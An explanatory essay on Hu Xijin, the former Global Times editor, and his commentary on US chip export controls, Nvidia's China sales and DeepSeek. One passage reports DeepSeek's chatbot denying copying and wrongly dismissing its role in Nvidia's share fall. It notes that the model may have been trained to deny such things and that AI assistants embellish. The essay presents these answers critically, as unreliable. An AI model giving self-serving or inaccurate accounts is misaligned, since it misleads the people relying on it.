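# Hu Xijin on DeepSeek, US chip controls and the US–China AI race

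## Who Hu Xijin is and why the commentary carries weight

Hu Xijin (born 1960) is a Chinese journalist and political commentator. From 2005 to December 2021 he edited Global Times, a nationalist tabloid published in Chinese and English under People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. He now writes under his own name, mainly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where he had about 24.8 million followers in 2024. His subjects there include US limits on chip sales to China, the chatbot ChatGPT and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He holds no government post, but he usually defends official policy and works within official censorship, so "state-aligned commentator" is a fair label.

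Hu served in the army before becoming a journalist. He entered a military college in Nanjing at 18 and joined the Party in 1986, according to The China Project's *Hu Xijin, China's greatest internet troll* (2020). In 1989, as a master's student in Russian, he joined the protesters in Tiananmen Square and left before the army cleared it. People's Daily then hired him as a reporter and later sent him to Yugoslavia, where he covered the war for three years. In Quartz's 2016 interview, *Global Times editor Hu Xijin on US-China relations, press freedom in China*, he said that seeing the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia break up had changed his mind about politics. He feared that China too might "lose control all of a sudden", and he repeated what an American reporter he had met in Yugoslavia advised, that the Party's leadership should never weaken. He became deputy editor of Global Times in 1996 and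 editor in 2005.

In that interview, Hu also distinguished an ideological contest between the United States and China, which he thought had faded, from a geopolitical one, which he thought unavoidable. He said Washington pushed back against China because China's rise threatened American dominance. If India had developed further and China had been weaker, he said, the United States would have competed with India and possibly teamed up with China. Someone who holds this view will tend to see an American security argument about a particular product as a pretext, whatever the details of the product.

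### Two bosses

The Quartz interviewer suggested that Hu had two bosses, the government and the market, and asked which counted for more. Hu accepted the description and said that on any one day the government did, "because if it is against us, it will sanction us." In the long run he ranked them equally, since a paper that lost its readers would lose its influence, and the government would then stop caring about it. Global Times had to cover its own costs, mostly from sales and advertising. Lin Mao's chapter on the paper's Weibo presence in Fang and Li's *China under Xi Jinping* (2024) gives its 2020 revenue as 176 million yuan and its net profit as 24.5 million.

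Nationalism drove sales of the Global Times. The paper began in 1993 as a weekly that ran gossip about political celebrities, and found its audience after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. According to Quartz's *Inside the Global Times, China's hawkish, belligerent state tabloid*, a special edition on the bombing sold 780,000 copies, nearly double the usual figure. Under Hu, the editorials became the main attraction. He dictated his opinions to an editor, who turned them into a text that sometimes ran under the byline Shan Renping. The China Project adds that he dictated on planes and even while driving, and that reporters sometimes went out to gather evidence for an opinion he already held. One of them, sent to Prince William's wedding in 2011, struggled to find any angry comments or protest. In such cases, reporters were told to keep looking.

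Hu admitted to Quartz that officials had sometimes ordered an editorial or asked for a particular angle, but he said this was rare. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, describes closer control, saying that Global Times funded itself but the state propaganda system mostly set the direction of its reporting. Officials also punished misjudgements. In 2016 the internet regulator reprimanded Global Times over an online poll asking whether China should take Taiwan by force. Hu was unbothered, saying "I'm still sitting here, right?"

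Zeng and Sparks (2020), in *Popular nationalism*, examined how the *Global Times* covered the US–China trade war. Some scholars argue that official nationalism, which stresses the unity of the Chinese people, has to make concessions to a popular nationalism that puts the Han majority first. If they are right, those concessions should appear in a mass-market official newspaper. Zeng and Sparks found none, and the coverage kept to the state's version of nationalism. The market therefore probably shaped Hu's tone and combativeness more than his position.

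According to Lin Mao's chapter, Global Times focused narrowly on trade early in the trade war. After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecoms company Huawei, in December 2018, the paper wrote more and more about a possible new Cold War. Mao credits Hu with a leading role in how the Chinese public came to understand the dispute. This is compatible with Zeng and Sparks, since an editor can lead a public discussion while staying within the official position.

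*China's Loudest Nationalist Steps Back* (Mozur and Liu, 2021) reports that investors, diplomats and pundits in both countries also scoured Hu's posts for hints of what Chinese leaders were thinking. Hu encouraged this by sometimes publishing government decisions a few hours before the government did, with the phrase "based on what I know". He told Quartz that he often got together with friends from the foreign ministry and the security department. "They can't speak willfully, but I can," he said. He also cautioned that there was sometimes a big gap between what officials thought and what became policy.

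Fang Kecheng, a communications professor quoted in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Combative China Editor Whose Tweets Moved Markets Retires* (2021), called Hu the symbol of "commercial nationalism" in China and pointed out that he was not a high-ranking official. The Australian Institute of International Affairs treats the uncertainty about his standing as deliberate, because it let the propaganda system send vague signals through Global Times without taking responsibility for them. Hu's Global Times editorials are therefore decent evidence of what some officials were content to have said in public, but poor evidence of what they were about to do.

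### Technology and decoupling in Global Times

China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, twelve years into Hu's editorship. The plan referred to building a "first-mover advantage", in DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). According to the China Justice Observer (2017), it aimed for China to draw level with the world's advanced countries by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead by 2030. After that date, people writing about technology for Party newspapers were working under an official schedule for overtaking the United States. They had to explain American resistance, and much of the argument concerned "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' economies and supply chains.

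Hu argued early on that decoupling would not happen. In August 2019, just after President Trump told American companies to look for alternatives to China, the American retailer Costco opened a shop in Shanghai and had to close it early because of the crowds. In a comment that Lin Mao quotes, Hu wrote that American companies had voted with their feet and "proved decoupling is a delusion". Costco's interest in Chinese shoppers is thin evidence for this, because Washington, not companies, has the final say on trade in goods it regards as strategic.

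By the following summer the paper was carrying a darker account. *Beef up technology and engage US with new mechanisms, exchanges*, a 9 June column by outside contributor Fang Xingdong (2020), described decoupling as one of several American tactics for containing China. Fang argued that the purpose of the "technological war" was dominance in science and technology, and that the United States would go after any country that threatened its position, including allies. He thought the United States should try to win through fair competition and faster innovation instead. He recommended that China strengthen its technology and keep talking to the Americans.

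The angriest of these pieces was Huanqiu's *The Attack on TikTok* (2020), published unsigned in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times on 3 August. Trump was then threatening to ban TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The author argued that Washington was worried less about national security in the narrow sense than about Chinese companies showing they could challenge US domination of high-tech information industries. If that counted as a threat to national security, the author wrote, then American security and American hegemony were the same thing. The author also asked which American law TikTok had broken, and claimed that China, by contrast, had only ever asked American firms to obey Chinese law.

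The last comparison fits poorly with the article's next paragraph, where the author defends China's refusal to admit Facebook and Twitter in their original versions. The question about the broken law is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't address the American worry about what Beijing might one day require of ByteDance. Even a company with a spotless record could face such demands. The author called these worries pure speculation. Any worry about the future is somewhat speculative, and the disagreement is over how speculative a worry can be and still justify a ban.

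Only the Costco comment is certainly Hu's. Fang wrote the column. Given how Hu ran the editorial page, an unsigned attack on Washington in August 2020 is unlikely to have appeared against his wishes, but someone else may have written it.

### Leaving the paper

On 16 December 2021, Hu announced on Weibo that he would turn 62 after the New Year and that it was time to retire. He would keep writing for Global Times as a "special commentator". Some observers accepted age as the reason, including the media commentator Andy Mok, who was quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Retiring China Global Times chief Hu Xijin is a tough-talking act to follow* as saying that Hu had simply reached the right age.

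However, sources told the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, that Hu had lost the job, for reasons that were not yet clear. The day before his announcement, a Hong Kong newspaper had reported that the central leadership wanted to strengthen the paper's "political guidance". The Diplomat's *Is China Putting Wolf Warriors on a Leash?* (2022) treats his departure as part of a wider change in tone. In May 2021 Xi Jinping had called on officials to present a "trustworthy, lovable, and respectable" China to the world, and over the following months several of the combative diplomats and editors known as wolf warriors fell quiet or left their posts.

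Hu had by then made enemies among nationalists too. Global Voices' *China's top propagandist Hu Xijin steps down* (2021) describes two quarrels. In May he criticised a post on a Party commission's Weibo account that set a Chinese rocket launch beside Indian funeral pyres during the pandemic, and online patriots attacked him as a closet liberal. Later he defended the computer maker Lenovo against the nationalist Sima Nan's accusations over an allegedly underpriced sale of state assets, and critics called his position an ideological mistake.

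No named official has confirmed that Hu was removed, but the choice of successors is more informative than the rumours. Hu had been both the paper's editor-in-chief and its Party secretary. Fan Zhengwei, a commentary editor at People's Daily, became Party secretary and president, and Wu Qimin, from the People's Daily international desk, became editor-in-chief. This looks like an attempt to supervise the paper more closely, and Hu's age provided a polite reason for the change.

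The nationalist writer Liu Jiming demanded that the propaganda authorities also take over Hu's social media accounts, arguing that he had built them up with a state newspaper behind him. Hu kept the accounts, and his Weibo following has grown a little from 23 million in 2020. But he lost the newsroom and his formal authority, so there is no longer good reason to treat his posts as advance notice from the government. He is still a Party member and still subject to censorship; Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024) reported that he fell silent online for more than a month from 27 July 2024. His posts now offer an experienced Party journalist's judgement about what he can safely tell a mass audience, and are not equivalent to Global Times editorials written under Fan and Wu.

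### Chips, export controls and the Entity List

Much of Hu's later commentary on technology concerns a dispute that took its present shape after he left the paper. The Biden administration issued its first wave of chip export controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, treats this coincidence as the start of a new era in the rivalry. These US rules bar the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, or require a licence for it. They also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would gain irreversible dominance.

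The Entity List, which is older and narrower than the 2022 controls, is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. It names specific companies and institutes, whereas the 2022 controls apply by type of product and by country. Chinese coverage often treats a listing as a flat ban. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, for example, said in *Demystifying the U.S.-China decoupling* (2019) that it prevents companies from buying from their American suppliers. In fact, the supplier may apply for a licence, and the department may grant it, refuse it or grant it for some goods only. For many listed companies the default is refusal, so in practice a listing is closer to a ban than the rules suggest.

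Chips matter this much because AI models need so much arithmetic. A large model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running huge quantities of text through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers to reduce them. Nearly all of that work is multiplication. An advanced AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, and its memory and connections are fast enough for many thousands of chips to work as a single machine. Answering users' questions takes the same kind of arithmetic. The processing power for all this is called compute. A developer cut off from the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, which takes more money, time and electricity, or look for methods that need less compute.

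A machine-written digest of Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) puts the American share of computing capacity for AI at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, with China's growing quickly. It also lists electricity generation among China's advantages, and China will need plenty of electricity because it has to rely on less efficient chips.

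## Hu's case that chip controls strengthen China, and the case against it

Hu thinks restrictions like these backfire. He argues that the United States turns to state power because American companies can't beat Chinese ones in the market. The pressure then pushes China to build its own supply, he says, and American firms lose their Chinese customers for good.

The claim about supply is plausible because a Chinese cloud company that can buy the best American chip has little reason to put up with a weaker Chinese one. As a result, according to the technology site Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), Chinese chipmakers had too few real workloads to expose their engineering problems and too little steady income to pay for rapid improvement. A ban on the American chip helps with both problems and makes buyers wary of going back. One Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's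 *H200s Sale* warned that Washington could revoke today's permission tomorrow "with a single tweet".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, makes much the same argument. Huxiu reports that in written testimony to the House of Representatives on 1 December 2026, Huang warned that excessive restrictions could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow before expanding abroad. Both men have reasons to say this, since Huang wants to sell chips to China and Hu wants American pressure to look futile.

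### From Meng Wanzhou to the 2022 controls

After Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in December 2018, Hu told the United States, "While you cannot beat Huawei in the market, do not use despicable means" (quoted in Lin Mao's chapter). American prosecutors accused Meng of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, a charge that has little to do with market competition. But Trump gave Hu's suspicion some support that month by saying he might intervene in the case if it helped a trade deal.

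Huawei was a good example for Hu because its history could support the view that Washington was punishing a successful competitor. It was a leader in telecoms equipment and had briefly been the world's biggest smartphone maker, according to TechCentral. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it lost access to the advanced chipmaking technology it needed for its phones.

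AI chips are a much worse example. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that Nvidia had held 95% of the Chinese market three or four years earlier. An American company had already won, and then its government stopped it from selling its best products there. The US was worried about what China, and especially its armed forces, might do with the chips, which Hu's claim about who wins in the market doesn't address.

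For the first year, the October 2022 controls also put less pressure on China than Hu's argument requires. CSIS, an American think tank, explains why in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The rules covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the connections, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a lightly re-engineered version of the more powerful H100, also avoided the controls.

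US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the mistake by December 2022, yet it didn't change the rules until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those twelve months were more than $9 billion, although this included some chips rarely used for AI. Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, were therefore using legally bought American hardware that was nearly top-class. Their progress in this period is weak evidence that China thrives when cut off from American chips.

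### What the Mate 60 Pro showed

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. Chinese social media users joked that Raimondo was now its spokesperson. Fortune (2023) reports that a teardown revealed an advanced processor made in China, and that Raimondo called the news "incredibly disturbing". SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, probably made the chip. ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) called it a real achievement.

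Global Times declared that the revival of Huawei's phones was "enough to prove that the US's extreme suppression has failed". Hu had stepped down as editor twenty months earlier, so this was the paper's statement rather than his, but his argument leads to the same overstated conclusion.

The processor was a "7-nanometre" chip, a label for a generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean more components fit into the same space. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had reached this generation in 2018. SMIC couldn't buy the newest machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon, so it used older ones and printed the finest layers in several passes. Global Voices (2023) reported that this made some people in the technology community doubt that the chip was a breakthrough. The method works, but each extra pass raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

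Raimondo told a House hearing in September 2023 that the United States had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale", according to Li's report on the Global Times website, *外媒:被议员询问访华时华为推出新手机,美商务部长回应了*. Making them at scale has remained difficult. A Chinese business commentary from December 2025, also in ChinaTalk's collection, cites reports that only 20% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 60% of the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. At those rates, SMIC has to make an average of five chips to get one that works, and TSMC fewer than two. The problem is worse for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger, so each one is more likely to have a defect.

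The phone did show that controls had not frozen Chinese chipmaking. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried about the lack of advanced Chinese chips. According to CSIS, Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS advises Washington to take this seriously, and says controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC down.

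Slowing China down may still be very valuable. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not match Nvidia and that the controls should stay. It calculates that the computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A Chinese industry that only doubled its output of computing power each year would fall further behind. The controls also interfere with the mechanism Hu relies on. The ban on selling advanced chips to China creates customers for Chinese chipmakers, but the ban on selling advanced chipmaking equipment limits how many chips they can make.

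### Buying or refusing Nvidia's chips

After the rules changed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a heavily cut-down chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese companies rushed to order it, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, while readers commenting on the news urged China to refuse it. American officials had made refusal more attractive by all but admitting that they approved the chip because it was weak and to hold Huawei back.

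Beijing soon moved against the H20. At the end of July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden features that could let an outsider monitor or disable a chip (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025). Nvidia denied that there was a backdoor. In August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster told consumers that they could decline a chip that was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" (translated in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). Officials then told technology companies to stop ordering the H20. Ali connects that instruction with an American remark about getting the Chinese "addicted" to US technology (*China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, 2025).

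The choice became harder on 8 December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

In an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, Hu called the American decision a *yangmou*, a scheme carried out in plain sight. He argued that Washington wanted Chinese companies to keep using American chips until they depended on them, which would increase American firms' profits and make China feel less urgency about developing its own chips.

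He was right about the motive. Wang and Delach explain in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued for the sales on the same grounds. The dependence would come largely from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A company that builds its models and tools on CUDA has to redo much of that work if it switches to Huawei's equivalent.

Hu stopped short of calling for a boycott. He wrote that if Beijing allowed limited purchases, every order had to speed up China's technological progress without eroding its determination to build independent capabilities. He added that China would never go back to absolute dependence on American chips. His test for purchases is hard to apply because a company that trains a better model on H200s speeds up Chinese AI, but the money it spends on them doesn't go to a Chinese chipmaker.

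Others quoted by Geopolitechs were more definite. Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecoms commentator, opposed large purchases because Washington could cut off supply at any time and, he said, China had no chip shortage. People who worked for Chinese cloud companies disagreed with him about the shortage. One said Chinese chips had only reached the level of the H20, and another said China lacked compute for training large models. Their companies buy the chips, so their word should count for more than Xiang's.

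Beijing hesitated to let the chips in. In January 2026, the week Washington formally approved the sales, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. Reuters' sources, cited in DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, didn't know whether the aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers or to bargain with Washington. Wang and Delach report that Beijing then authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered also requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips. The approvals didn't immediately lead to orders, and in May Nvidia still could not say whether it would sell any H200s in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

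Hu returned to the subject on 12 November 2026, in *惨遭合谋补刀，黄仁勋陷入绝境黯然辞职*. He wrote that Nvidia was eager to sell the H200 and the US Commerce Department had agreed, but China had issued no import permits for it. He cited unnamed reports of 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. He added that many people in China wanted to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether because that would make Chinese chips improve faster.

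Nvidia's accounts don't quite fit this. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from the chip generation that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to China.com's *英伟达没有黄仁勋的第一周 财报会透露微妙气氛* (2026). An H200 usually costs $30,000 to $40,000, so that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips. Either some of them reached Chinese buyers, or Nvidia counted chips that went only as far as Hong Kong. The 600,000 chips in Hu's article would be worth $18 billion or more, so his figure needs a better source than he gave.

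If Hu is right about the permits, though, Beijing itself rejected the chips. American controls gave Chinese leaders a good reason to distrust Nvidia, but Nvidia lost its Chinese customers partly because of Chinese policy.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

Hu wrote his November article in response to Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Newspapers had reported extramarital affairs, and one of the women was alleged to be a Chinese spy. In a short post that evening, *胡锡进：黄仁勋辞职，这将对华人在美处境产生深远影响*, Hu called the outcome close to a "national security coup" against business. In the longer article he wrote that American intelligence had almost certainly fed material to the New York Times. He predicted that ethnic Chinese people would find it harder to get important jobs in the United States.

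Hu offered no evidence for the leak. Nvidia's chairman told investors that Huang had left because his personal conduct broke company standards. The board brought him back eleven days after he resigned. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes the board as having "received input from senior levels of the United States government". Hu was right that national security politics surrounded the affair, but Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Both of Hu's pieces predate the reinstatement and the Senate hearing of 3 December, at which senators from both parties questioned Huang for more than three hours.

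Hu's anger is also in some tension with his argument. In the same article, he called Huang's policy of selling weaker chips to China a clever way to prolong Chinese dependence. If he is right, the fall of the policy's main advocate should have been good news for China's chipmakers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained many restricted American chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTechNews. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, DW reports. The company says it was a victim of the scheme.

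The way Nvidia sells its chips makes smuggling hard to stop. It usually sells to server makers, which sell complete machines to cloud companies and data centres, and the machines may change hands again. Huang told senators that Nvidia knows its customers but struggles to track its customers' customers. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after Megaspeed refused to let inspectors see some unopened equipment. American investigators are still trying to determine whether Megaspeed's chips reached China.

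Smuggling on this scale counts against the controls. In *Jensen Huang*, a December 2026 article for the British magazine Prospect, Hilton concludes that they failed because of loopholes and Trump's wavering. But the smuggling also counts against Hu's argument, because buyers don't take legal risks to get American chips if Chinese ones are good enough. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal.

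Other Chinese companies rented American chips in foreign data centres and trained their models over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Huang told the Senate hearing that there was basically no difference between what a Chinese company could do with chips rented in Singapore and what it could do with its own.

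In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. It also introduced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Huxiu says the rule requires licences for remote access itself. ChinaTechNews reads it more narrowly, saying it requires licences to ship top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese clients but leaves the renting unregulated. The narrower reading looks right, since Congress is still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22.

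Even so, the rule has had effects. Server makers told some customers in South-East Asia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The affected projects included a Singapore company's plan to rent advanced chips to ByteDance.

### Nvidia's sales and China's supply

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business, as one would expect from Hu's argument. China brought in $17 billion, or 13% of the company's revenue, in the year to January 2025, according to Ni's report for Global Times, *黄仁勋在华宣布消息,预计不久后启动交付,英伟达获准向中国出口H20芯片*. In the quarter to October 2026, it brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of revenue. Nvidia has since stopped delivering those chips to China and expects no revenue from them in the following quarter.

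The damage to Nvidia is much harder to find. China.com reports that the company's total revenue in that quarter was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier. Sales to other customers have more than replaced the lost Chinese sales. A Chinese rival could still grow at home and then compete abroad, as Huang fears, but so far this doesn't show in Nvidia's sales.

Chinese companies are now shifting spending to Chinese chips. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported on 2 December 2026 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were changing their plans for 2027. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips but was considering moving up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba planned to put more money into its own chip business, T-Head, and ByteDance might spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon.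 The day before the report, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, designed its newest model, M4, with Huawei's and T-Head's hardware in mind.

This is the best evidence for Hu. Washington tightened a rule, and within weeks some of China's largest buyers were planning to give Chinese chipmakers the orders and engineering experience they had lacked. But four years into the controls, Tencent had still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia in one year. DeepSeek's code is for answering users' questions, which is less demanding than training. Huxiu itself expects the change to make development harder in the short term and perhaps delay some of the most advanced Chinese models.

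Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency can be misleading evidence that the controls strengthen China. Morgan Stanley estimated that China met 34% of its own demand for AI chips in 2024 and would meet 82% by 2027, according to a commentary in ChinaTalk's collection. That percentage rises when Chinese factories make more chips, but also when imports fall, even if the country ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had.

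The number of chips is a better guide. In December 2025 Wu Zihao, a former TSMC engineer who now runs a Chinese chip company, estimated shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips at between 500,000 and one million, mostly to government-backed buyers. No other Chinese maker had passed 100,000. Cambricon expected to double its shipments to about 150,000 in 2026. Wu estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million chips. The controls have given China's chipmakers plenty of willing customers, but on these figures the chipmakers could meet only a fraction of their demand.

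## Hu on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and how far China is behind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable on the market. People in China discussed it widely, even though OpenAI didn't offer it on the mainland. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* mentions a Nikkei Asia report that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and others not to offer access to ChatGPT, and describes a general feeling that a successful Chinese substitute would be preferable. Dated records of Hu's own reaction in those months are hard to find. The reliable record of his views on the gap between Chinese and American AI starts with DeepSeek in January 2025.

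### The posts of January 2025

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had helped start. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

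Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for any listed American company, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025). American and European technology stocks together lost nearly $1 trillion. Investors reasoned that if a small Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, the big American companies might be buying far more chips than they needed.

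According to Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*, Hu wrote on Weibo the next day that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech" and put an "explosive question mark" over the American habit of developing technology with enormous investment. He added that no Chinese startup had ever changed a whole industry's expectations so much. His post was milder than some others. One Weibo user declared that the chip ban had failed completely and had hurt the Americans more than the Chinese.

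The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* quotes Hu on the chip controls. He applied his old argument about Huawei to AI models, writing that a country with China's technological resources "cannot truly be suppressed" and that sanctions in one area would only spur broader progress, which might eventually overtake the United States. He thought American chip policy "may ultimately backfire".

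On 29 January he was more restrained. He acknowledged that China's overall technological capability did not match America's, though he thought DeepSeek had proved that it had tremendous explosive power. He also said that China had not orchestrated the event. He pointed out that Trump had talked about DeepSeek and American shares had plunged, while the Chinese government had made no official statement. Liang had attended a government roundtable, but nobody knew what he had said there and journalists couldn't get an interview. Hu's claim is easy to accept as far as the market goes, since Beijing could hardly have arranged a panic on Wall Street, but it doesn't show how closely officials had been following the company.

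### The chatbot's denial

OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models for training, and in the same post Hu asked DeepSeek's chatbot for an honest answer about whether DeepSeek had stolen the technology. According to Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'*, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the chatbot compared the charge to being suddenly accused in class of copying homework after spending all night solving the problems. It attributed the suspicion to commercial competition or geopolitics. Hu also thought the motives were political.

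The exchange is funny, but it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek did. A chatbot writes its answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, using patterns from its training and the wording of the question. It can't look up the company's contracts or training records, and asking it to be honest doesn't give it that access. DeepSeek could also have trained the model to deny such things. A confession wouldn't have been evidence either. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. That could have come from copying, or from the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online.

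The answer, that DeepSeek had nowhere to steal from because OpenAI had never released its model, also missed the point of the accusation. DeepSeek was accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require access to the original model itself. A developer can send a very large number of questions to the paid service and train on the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

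Hu shared another answer that week in which the chatbot listed six reasons for Nvidia's fall, including interest rates and high valuations, and concluded that the fall had "nothing to do with DeepSeek". R1 had come out a week before the crash, so its training can't have covered the crash, and the chatbot's answer must have come from a web search or guesswork. Hu had just credited DeepSeek with changing the expectations of an entire industry, so he presumably didn't believe the chatbot's conclusion.

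He now uses AI for more serious work. On 1 October 2026 readers noticed that he had left a line from an AI assistant at the end of his National Day essay. In his reply, *胡锡进回应用AI写国庆文被发现后冲上热搜* (2026), he wrote that AI checks his articles for factual errors and does this very well. He also dictates to it, and says he has to tell it each time not to embellish. This tendency to embellish is a good reason not to rely on DeepSeek's chatbot to judge whether DeepSeek is guilty.

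### What the model cost and which chips it used

The training cost that frightened investors, about $5.6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model from which it made R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training took about two months on 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that last step at $294,000. These are real and impressively low costs for the final runs, but it makes no sense to compare them with an American company's whole AI budget.

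Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024. The cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling roughly fourfold a year, so a much cheaper model was due by the time DeepSeek released V3. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected saving, which supports a modest version of what Hu wrote about American invincibility.

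Hu's doubts about American spending look weaker now. Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models instead of buying fewer chips, because better models are worth so much. Nvidia's continued growth fits this argument well.

The chips are the bigger problem for Hu's claim that sanctions spur progress, because the 2022 controls did not cover the H800. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in the week of the crash that export controls work with a delay, because data centres keep using chips they bought before a rule changed. He also pointed out that compute matters for serving customers as well as for training models.

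Some evidence supports Hu here, though. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slower connections, so they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between machines. They also designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. Scarcity probably made such work more urgent. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an American research group critical of Washington's technology policy, also thought that DeepSeek had exposed multiple policy failures, and complained that officials were responding with more of the same policies.

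But DeepSeek published these methods, so American companies can use them too, on better chips and many more of them. Efficiency lets a developer with less compute do more with it, but having more compute is still an advantage.

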